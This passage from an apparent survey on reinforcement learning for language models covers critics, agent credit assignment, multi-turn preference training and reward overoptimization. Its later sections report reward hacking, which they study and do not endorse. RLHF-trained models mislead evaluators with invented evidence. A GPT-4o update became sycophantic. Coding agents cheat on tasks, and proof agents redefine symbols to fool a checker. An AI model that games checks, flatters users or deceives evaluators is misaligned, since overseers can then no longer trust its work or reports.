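With the standard critic, λ = 0 removed most or all of the benefit of training. Ahmadian and colleagues found a similar result in preference learning, where λ = 0 was the worst setting. With the better critic, λ = 0 was by far the best choice. Which λ works therefore depends on the quality of the critic, and λ = 1 is not a general rule for text.

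The better critic brought almost no benefit at λ = 0.99. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to the high λ, which they say relies on the final reward and uses the critic only as a baseline. That is true of short responses, but the final reward has a weight of only 0.004% for a token 1,000 tokens before the end. In long solutions, each token's credit at λ = 0.99 is mostly the sum of the changes in value over the next hundred tokens or so. This averages out some of a poor critic's errors, but with a good critic it blurs the difference between a mistake and the correction that follows.

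The comparison with GRPO is uneven because GRPO learned from only 1,024 responses, whereas the critics had first been trained on 32 attempts at each prompt in three maths datasets. The comparison between the two critics is fairer because both used the same earlier data and policy training.

### Unsuited to text or poorly trained?

The results at λ = 0 are strong evidence against the view that critics are unsuited to text. A language model can learn to estimate the value of unfinished solutions well enough to train a policy on those estimates alone. But "poorly trained" doesn't quite describe the standard critic. In this experiment, it failed at λ = 0 even though it had a large dataset and finished training before the policy changed, which is essentially value pretraining.

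The critic lacked information. Manvi and colleagues checked this by training new critics to reproduce the values of their best critic, so that the targets no longer depended on the luck of a single outcome. A critic given only the problem and the unfinished solution reached a correlation of 0.57 with those values on new data. Adding the correct answer raised this to 0.70. Cleaner targets and the correct answer were therefore not enough for a new critic to match the best one.

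In principle, the problem and the text so far determine the value for a given policy, but to compute it, a critic would have to solve the problem and predict how the policy will continue. In ordinary CartPole, a critic needs only four numbers to recognize that the pole is about to fall. The assumption that a network can learn a state's value from the state alone is therefore much less reliable for text, though the altered control tasks show that it also becomes unreliable in control when rewards are rare.

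This evidence is too limited to justify bringing critics back into preference learning. Manvi and colleagues tested one small model on maths problems with rewards of 1 or 0, and their critic stayed fixed during a short training run. Over thousands of updates, the policy would change and the critic's information about its behaviour would gradually become outdated. The critic also needs a long input and several attempts at every prompt. GRPO already samples those attempts, so the extra compute is mainly for running the critic over all that text.

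An accurate critic could be easier to train in preference learning than in maths. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model already encodes much of what earns a high score, and chat responses are often shorter than maths solutions, so there is less to predict. But the score is a learned estimate of quality, so a critic that predicts it accurately would also give precise credit to any phrase that raises the score without improving the response.

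## Experiments with conversations and tools, where dynamics return

While a model writes a single response, the next state depends only on what the model writes. Once a user replies or a tool returns a result, the next state also contains text that the policy did not choose. The same database query may succeed one day and time out the next. A customer may know things that never appear in the conversation. Some actions are also irreversible. A model can correct a wrong sentence in the next one, but it may be unable to recover a payment it has sent to the wrong account.

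### Turns as actions

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, define a conversation as a *turn-level MDP*:

- The state s_h contains all messages so far, ending with the user's h-th message.
- The action y_h is the model's entire next message.
- The dynamics draw the user's reply from a distribution that depends on the conversation, and append it.
- The reward is a score for the finished conversation.

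The same definition works for an agent that uses tools, with tool results in place of user messages. If the conversation has only one turn, the problem reduces to the contextual bandit. With more turns, credit assignment must determine both which message helped and which tokens within it helped.

When replies are random, the task can no longer be restated as a single choice of a sequence of actions, because a good second message depends on a reply the agent has not yet seen. The agent instead needs a plan for each possible reply.

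If part of the world is hidden, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP). The environment has a true state, such as the full contents of a database, but the agent sees only observations, such as query results. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) defines agent tasks this way, with deterministic transitions between the true states. These transitions can still look random to an agent that sees only part of the state. In practice, the policy uses the history of messages in place of the true state.

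Hidden information also makes it harder to assign blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, distinguishes bad decisions from reasonable ones made without crucial information. A failed search can also be useful if the agent learns something from it.

### Why environment tokens stay out of the loss

If o stands for messages from the environment, a for the agent's messages and h for the history before each one, the probability of a whole interaction is

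p(τ) = p(o₀) × π(a₀|h₀) × P(o₁|h₀, a₀) × π(a₁|h₁) × P(o₂|h₁, a₁) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that neither the tasks nor the environment dynamics depend on the policy's parameters, so their terms have a gradient of zero. This leaves

∇J = E[ R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a_t|h_t) ]

where the sum covers only the tokens that the agent wrote.

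Training software has to *mask* the environment's tokens, excluding them from the update, because it stores the interaction as one text and the language model assigns a probability to every token in it. Without the mask, an update would also train the model to write the search results that appeared in successful attempts, and a retrieved passage of 500 tokens could outweigh the ten-token query that found it. The masked text stays in the context, so the model still learns how to respond to it.

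### A correct call that fails 30% of the time

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory or search a database first, and currently does each half of the time. Searching is the right choice, but 30% of searches return an error. The agent answers correctly 90% of the time when the search succeeds, 10% when it returns an error, and 20% when the agent answers from memory. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

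A search is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Before the agent chooses, the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.43, so the true advantage of searching is 0.23. The table shows the credit a search receives under three methods, each with a baseline of 0.43.

| What happens after the search | Share of searches | Final reward | Value after the tool's result | Value of the search itself |
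|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results, correct answer | 63% | +0.57 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| Results, wrong answer | 7% | −0.43 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| Error, correct answer | 3% | +0.57 | −0.33 | +0.23 |
| Error, wrong answer | 27% | −0.43 | −0.33 | +0.23 |

All three methods give an average credit of +0.23, but the standard deviation of the credit is 0.47 with the final reward, 0.37 with the value after the result, and zero with the exact value of the search. The average credit is two standard errors above zero after about 17 searches with the final reward and 10 with the value after the result.

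The credit in the fourth column comes from a critic that estimates the value of states. It removes the luck of the final answer but still penalizes the search for the tool's error. The last column requires a Q-value, which evaluates the action before its result arrives. The two kinds of credit are the same within a single response, but with tools they differ by the luck term that random transitions add to DPO.

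*RTPO* shows that the advantage of a whole attempt mixes the effect of one turn with the effects of earlier states and later chance, and concludes that this advantage is not a valid credit signal for the turn. *TRACE* (2026) objects that a final reward can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same attempt. Both are right about single attempts, but the credit is still correct on average, so their objection is about how much data training needs.

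Some teams discard training data affected by tool errors. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent with RLOO and excludes failed attempts caused by timeouts or server errors, to stop the model from learning spurious behaviour. In the example, excluding searches that ended in both an error and a wrong answer would raise their apparent success rate from 66% to 90%. That makes sense if the errors occur only in the training system. If the tool is just as unreliable in use, the agent would learn to prefer it to a dependable alternative that succeeds 80% of the time.

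### Preference training on whole conversations

Preference training usually optimizes only the next reply, with the earlier turns as a long prompt. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater often can't judge a reply without seeing what follows. For example, a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user's response makes a much better answer possible.

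To test this, they trained a small language model as a teacher and had another play a student with particular learning habits. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences in place of people. The single-turn method compared two replies at the same point in a conversation by their likely effect on it. The multi-turn method compared two complete conversations and used a critic that estimated one value per turn. Both methods then used RLHF with a learned reward.

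Gemini Ultra chose the multi-turn teacher's conversations 55% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 82% of the time with three-billion-parameter models. A stronger single-turn baseline compared two replies after continuing the conversation from each. A smaller judge model chose the multi-turn teacher over this baseline 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimating a reply's value from continued conversations produces estimates that become outdated as the policy changes.

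The smaller judge's choices do not fit a single quality score per teacher. When each teacher was compared with the model before preference training, the judge preferred the single-turn teacher 84% of the time and the multi-turn teacher 79% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the multi-turn teacher should then win 42% of direct comparisons with the single-turn one, but it won 60%. This may be why dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption helped. A method that learned directly from comparisons between its own conversations beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time with the smaller models and 86% with the larger ones, as judged by Gemini Ultra. This effect is at least as large as that of switching from replies to conversations.

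Gao and colleagues add a second objection to training only on the last reply. The earlier turns in a dataset usually come from another model, but a deployed model has to continue from its own replies, including its mistakes. This mismatch between the states in training and those in use is called *covariate shift*. Robots that learn by imitation have the same problem, because a small error can take them to a state that no demonstration covers.

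Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies at that point and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The update adjusts the policy so that

(1/η) × [ log( π(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) − log( π(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s) ) ] ≈ r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′)

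Here y and y′ are the two replies, and η controls the size of the update. The left side resembles DPO, but REFUEL minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The best fit is then the average of the right side, so lucky and unlucky replies from the user cancel out. In the earlier example with two doors, REFUEL with η = 1 would learn the best policy, whereas DPO would wrongly lower the odds of the risky door.

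The experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model acting as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the model before this training. The table shows win rates for four versions that use the same kind of regression update.

| Who wrote the earlier turns | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
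|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | All | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | All | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

With 500 test conversations, each turn's win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences mean little. The ten-point gap at turn 5 between the first and last rows is much clearer. Gao and colleagues report that REFUEL outperforms the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations, which is true at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model averaged 61.2% over all five turns.

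In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's replies. On one dataset, the model trained with REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while a model trained only on the last turn, with the earlier turns taken from the dataset, won 70.4%. The gap was smaller on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, at 82.8% against 79.6%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from training the model to continue from its own replies, even when the user does not react to them.

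Both studies relied on language models as users and judges. REFUEL needs a simulated user because it returns to an earlier turn and continues the conversation from there twice, and a person would remember the first attempt.

### Credit across an agent's turns

Most research on agents uses automatic checks of the result instead of preferences. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements: an outcome reward only, outcome and intermediate rewards merged into one total at the end, and separate rewards for each turn.

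Their first experiment used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. With outcome rewards only, the model ended up making no successful searches, and its accuracy fell from 4.7% before training to zero. With intermediate rewards added, it answered 33.5% of questions correctly when the two kinds of reward were merged and 50.1% when they were kept separate. Both versions use the same kinds of reward, so the gap supports assigning credit by turn. But the separate version also rescales the intermediate and outcome rewards independently, which changes their relative weight.

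This version of GRPO samples several actions from each state it reaches, so longer tasks take much more compute. With eight samples per turn, a four-turn task requires 8³ = 512 attempts at each question. For searches of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO and had another language model score each turn. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 43.2% to 44.7%. They describe this as an improvement of about 3.5%, which is the relative gain. The turn scores also added information that the outcome reward lacked, so the result does not isolate the effect of timing.

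Training on each turn as an independent example lowered accuracy to 29.3%. The model earned high scores for individual turns but often failed to answer the question, which suggests it optimized each turn at the expense of the final result.

They also tested Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. PPO with separate rewards had the highest success rate. However, each puzzle had only one box, so the reward for placing it came only when the puzzle was solved. Before that, the turn rewards included only a reward for the response's format and a small penalty for each step. The experiment shows that the method can work when mistakes are permanent, but the rewards did not identify which push was the mistake.

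A broader comparison had no clear winner. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on four tasks. They tested GRPO, PPO and GiGPO. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts, so it requires states to recur. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, with the smaller model first.

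| Method | Crossing a frozen lake | Programming | Calling functions | Querying databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6 / 58.5 | 48.3 / 56.8 | 26.4 / 37.8 | 33.5 / 40.8 |
| GRPO | 72.4 / 78.0 | 59.0 / 66.5 | 30.2 / 45.0 | 46.0 / 49.4 |
| GiGPO | 76.5 / 71.5 | 58.8 / 58.7 | 31.3 / 43.5 | 45.0 / 45.6 |
| PPO | 80.0 / 85.0 | 55.0 / 64.8 | 33.4 / 48.0 | 41.0 / 45.0 |
| Maximum turns | 70 | 10 | 24 | 10 |

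PPO did best on the two tasks with the most turns, and GRPO did best on the two with ten turns. This would fit the idea that PPO's critic becomes more useful as tasks get longer, but four tasks are too few to establish it. The frozen lake is a grid where positions recur, which should suit GiGPO, but GiGPO beat GRPO there only with the smaller model.

Zhu and colleagues also examined what the four-billion-parameter model had learned from GRPO. They gave the trained and untrained versions the same situations and scored the next action each chose. On the frozen lake, where they could calculate exact Q-values, the trained model chose a better action than the untrained one in only 42.8% of situations. When they deliberately inserted a mistake first, it chose better in 65.7% and went on to succeed in 51.3% of attempts, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. The programming results were similar.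 Training had mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors, which helps little when an error can't be undone.

Recovery also takes time. With a quarter of the usual turns, the eight-billion-parameter model solved 31.5% of programming tasks after GRPO, compared with 42.8% before it. A final reward without discounting gives the agent no reason to finish early, because wasted turns don't reduce the reward if the agent succeeds before the limit. A discount per turn would make each wasted turn reduce it. Zhu and colleagues instead varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left. This raised the success rate with a quarter of the turns to 45.5% and left it about the same with the full number.

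Performance on long tasks can also improve without finer credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can suffice in AppWorld, a set of long tasks with everyday apps, if training includes many complete attempts at each task and keeps the hardest tasks. It attributes weak results partly to shortened attempts and outdated samples. *VETTA* (2026) instead refines credit by training a critic with separate value estimates for turns and tokens.

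### Control techniques that have returned

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published from January 2024 to July 2026 and traces many of their methods to earlier work on control. The table shows four examples.

| Control technique | How it assigns credit | Version for language models | What makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical critic | Evaluates whole turns, then trains the tokens within them | ArCHer | A critic trained on stored interactions |
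| Return redistribution | Credits each step with the change in predicted return | SPA-RL | A small network that predicts progress |
| Hindsight credit | Reassesses each action once the outcome is known | HCAPO | A language model that writes alternative turns |
| Counterfactual baseline | Compares the outcome with what a default action would have produced | C3 | A language model that estimates the other outcome |

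ArCHer's critic estimates the Q-value of each message. If the estimates are accurate, they give the credit in the last column of the search example. SPA-RL credits each turn with the change in predicted progress. If that prediction takes the tool's result into account, the credit includes the luck in that result, as in the fourth column.

HCAPO and C3 depend on a language model's account of what would otherwise have happened. Other methods use a language model directly as the critic. During training, the critic in SWEET-RL receives the correct answer and the rest of the interaction, while the policy receives only the information it will have when in use. Zhang considers language-model critics distinctive, with no direct equivalent in earlier reinforcement learning.

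Such accounts can be plausible and still wrong. Zhang proves that a record of the text, action and reward may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarted a server exactly when it was down, the log omits the server's condition, and every task succeeded. Perhaps restarting rescued the tasks on broken servers and would have been harmless on healthy ones. Or perhaps the broken servers would have recovered by themselves, and restarting healthy ones would have ruined their tasks. The log is the same in both cases. Policy gradients avoid this problem when the agent chooses its actions from the recorded text alone, because the hidden condition then can't influence the choice. A language model judging old logs can still get this wrong, because the logged actions may have depended on conditions the log omits.

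The direct test is to restore the situation and try another action. For an agent, this means restoring files, web sessions and any other hidden state as well as the text. Zhang reports that resetting this kind of environment can take from seconds to minutes, which makes sampling many endings from each turn slow.

Zhang does not rank the methods, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. Only 10 of the 42 papers Zhang audited in detail report repeated training runs. Zhang is also inconsistent about how much harder long tasks are, stating in one section that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with a single response, but later that no universal multiplier exists. The later statement is correct, because the noise depends on the baseline and how much the outcomes vary, as well as the number of turns.

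### How far practice has moved

Research has moved towards agents faster than it has adopted new ways of assigning credit. Of the 56 papers in Zhang's survey that propose a core method, 31 deal with agents or with both agents and reasoning. One set of software-engineering runs that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Yet Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic still dominate post-training, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the full return. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that many search agents learn from one final reward. It calls this approach simple and robust but slow to credit important early steps. These surveys cover published research, so they don't show how much of companies' training is devoted to agent tasks.

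The one-step view is still accurate when a task ends with the model's first response, as in summarization, translation or a maths problem without tools. It is also accurate for the last reply in a conversation if the conversation histories used in training resemble those in actual use. For earlier replies, it works only if the score includes the reply's effect on later turns.

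## Observed failures common to control and text

Critics, clipping and credit assignment affect how well a policy maximizes its reward, but they can't correct a reward that is wrong. A policy can raise a learned reward without doing what people want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Reward hacking appeared first in games and simulated robots, and soon afterwards in text.

### Exploiting the learned reward

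In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games while new comparisons kept arriving for the reward model. They then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

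In most games, the learned rewards matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that agents can exploit slightly mistimed rewards. For example, if a reward model gives a reward just before the agent picks up a jewel, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the jewel and backing away.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in summaries. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a hand-written measure of word overlap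 with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they used the reward model.

Tracing such curves with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a network:

1. A reward model with six billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, serves as the true or "gold" reward. It labels 100,000 pairs of responses.
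2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels.
3. A policy is then optimized against a proxy, either by PPO or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
4. The gold model scores the result.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas describe the gain in gold reward R:

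Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly overoptimization cancels it. Each method has its own values of α and β. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

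For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization under the two methods.

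Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not reduce overoptimization, at least across the two sizes tested. The policy with six billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

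Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold reward still rises. It would fall only if the proxy became less reliable as the policy changed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

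Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the curve's shape remains uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reduced overoptimization by combining several reward models, as the first control experiments had done. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer would need to decide how many labels to buy.

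Policies can exploit errors in the reward in both games and text, but the exploits differ. In a game, a policy can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly by moving in a loop. Text has no such loops, so the policy has to find a type of text that the reward model overrates.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty is the standard defence in text. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. Overestimating a response's reward by one point therefore makes that response e^(1/β) times too likely relative to others. This factor is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at InstructGPT's β = 0.02. Training normally stops long before it reaches this optimum, so with a weak penalty much of the protection comes from stopping early.

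Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. Varying its strength did not change the gold reward the policy earned after moving a given distance. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore trained without the penalty in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

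*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that limiting the KL divergence can fail completely when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

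Suppose a response from the reference policy has an error larger than x with probability 1/x² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in a light-tailed one. A new policy can choose responses with large errors slightly more often and leave everything else almost unchanged. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least about 10 points in this way.

| Size of error exploited | Share of responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
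|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, exploiting larger errors takes less KL divergence. The policy can reach any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while nearly all of its responses are no better than before. With the light tail, the required KL divergence stays near 10.

The proof for language models uses the fact that the environment only appends tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy that controls every token can shift probability to any set of responses. In an environment with random transitions, the policy has less control over the outcome.

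The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, since the reward model may overrate responses that are bad in some way.

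One study looked for heavy-tailed rewards by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one of them. The distributions were mostly close to normal, although one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. The study also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. The two models therefore seem safe from this failure, but newer ones may not be. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents unbounded errors, but a policy can still exploit a bounded reward, as coding agents do when they cheat on tests.

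### Reward models that go stale

A reward model also becomes less reliable when the policy changes but no new labels are collected. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley could repeat endlessly. Early comparisons come from a nearly random player that constantly misses the ball. They provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad, but probably little about how to win a point.

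The usual training schedule avoided persistent reward hacking by spreading out the labels. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before training and 6,300 during it. When an agent found a loophole, clips of the behaviour soon reached the labellers, who could mark it as bad. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially with noisy labels, but the researchers saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Those models had learned from every stage of a successful run, so examples of good play were not enough. The labels also had to cover the mistakes of the agent being trained.

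*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers may not help in text. Suppose people like detail up to a point, but the reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of detail. If the starting policy writes terse answers, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, and unlimited comparisons of terse answers will not change that. Once the policy writes very detailed answers, the line is wrong, and training pushes the policy towards still more detail. A reward model flexible enough to represent people's preferences exactly would not have this problem if its data covered both terse and detailed answers.

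In the early text experiments, fresh labels helped with summaries but not with style. A likely reason is that a fluent starting model already writes some cheerful or vivid text, so early comparisons cover most of what the reward model needs to recognize. A random Pong player, by contrast, almost never plays well. Preference learning on text can therefore rely on a fixed dataset for longer, but not indefinitely.

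Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what retraining would add. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, about 0.69βd. But the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. It also implies that the best achievable reward grows in proportion to k without limit, which can't be true.

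*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. The most robust choice was to restart each round from the original policy instead of continuing from the last one, which loses some progress but also removes any exploits the previous policy had learned.

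Some recent methods update the reward model continuously. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains one model to write critiques and another to score them. Before each policy update, it retrains the scoring model on critiques from the current policy, using examples with human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards training the policy and reward model together. Its own method improves the reward model using groups of new responses from the policy. Such self-supervised updates can keep scores consistent as the text changes, but they can't replace human judgement about behaviour that no labeller has seen.

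### Behaviour that looks right to the evaluator

Fresh labels help only if labellers can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Labellers watching from one angle rewarded this, and more comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

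Labellers can also reward the wrong thing even when they see everything clearly. In the Atari experiments, people comparing clips of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Agents sometimes learned to miss the ball because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalized deaths, although the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

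In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the equivalent in text, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either a reward model for this task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

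In the second task, a model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to judge each one. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how people checked programs. Because people mostly wrote a few simple tests, the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the effect of training. The false positive rate is how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

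| Measure | Questions, task reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on questions and wrote slightly more tests for the programs. After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen. One such program passed only 27% of the problem's full test suite. The original model's program passed 58%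 but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The most likely cause of the misleading behavior is therefore the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models are old and small by current standards, and people with more time or better tools would have caught more errors. Still, nobody designed these rewards to encourage deception, and the general reward came from a widely used source of human preferences.

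In both domains, the policy's reward depends on what the evaluator notices. The robot hand exploited a missing view, which the engineers could easily supply once they recognized the problem. The readers had the whole passage but not enough time to check it. Gao and colleagues' experiments can't detect this failure because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

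The best-documented case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

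The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the positive evaluation and trial results.

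In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates a reply immediately can't yet know where the advice will lead, and preference training on single replies has the same problem. Unlike the labellers watching the robot hand, users may have judged accurately whether they liked a reply, but a reply they liked wasn't necessarily good for them.

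This is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not report a version of the update with only the user ratings removed. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The case still shows that a reward can favour bad behaviour even when the developer's evaluations and user trials look good.

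### Reward hacking by agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from agents whose work an automatic checker accepts or rejects. These rewards are not learned from human preferences, but a checker can also be a flawed measure of what people want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined how leading models attempt difficult programming tasks. The models usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched the project's history for the solution only when their own attempts stalled. Such cheating was rare on easy problems, so a test of easy problems would miss most of it.

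Separating real progress from cheating requires a second, stricter measure, like the gold model in the overoptimization experiments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design during training. Four open models learn with GRPO from a checker with loopholes, while a strict checker audits their programs without affecting the reward. A gap between the two pass rates shows that some programs pass by exploiting the loopholes.

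Reports from real agent systems suggest that exploits can spread between agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an incident in which Google DeepMind agents were working on mathematical proofs, and one discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem. This made an unproven conjecture trivially true, but the checker detected no change in its text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

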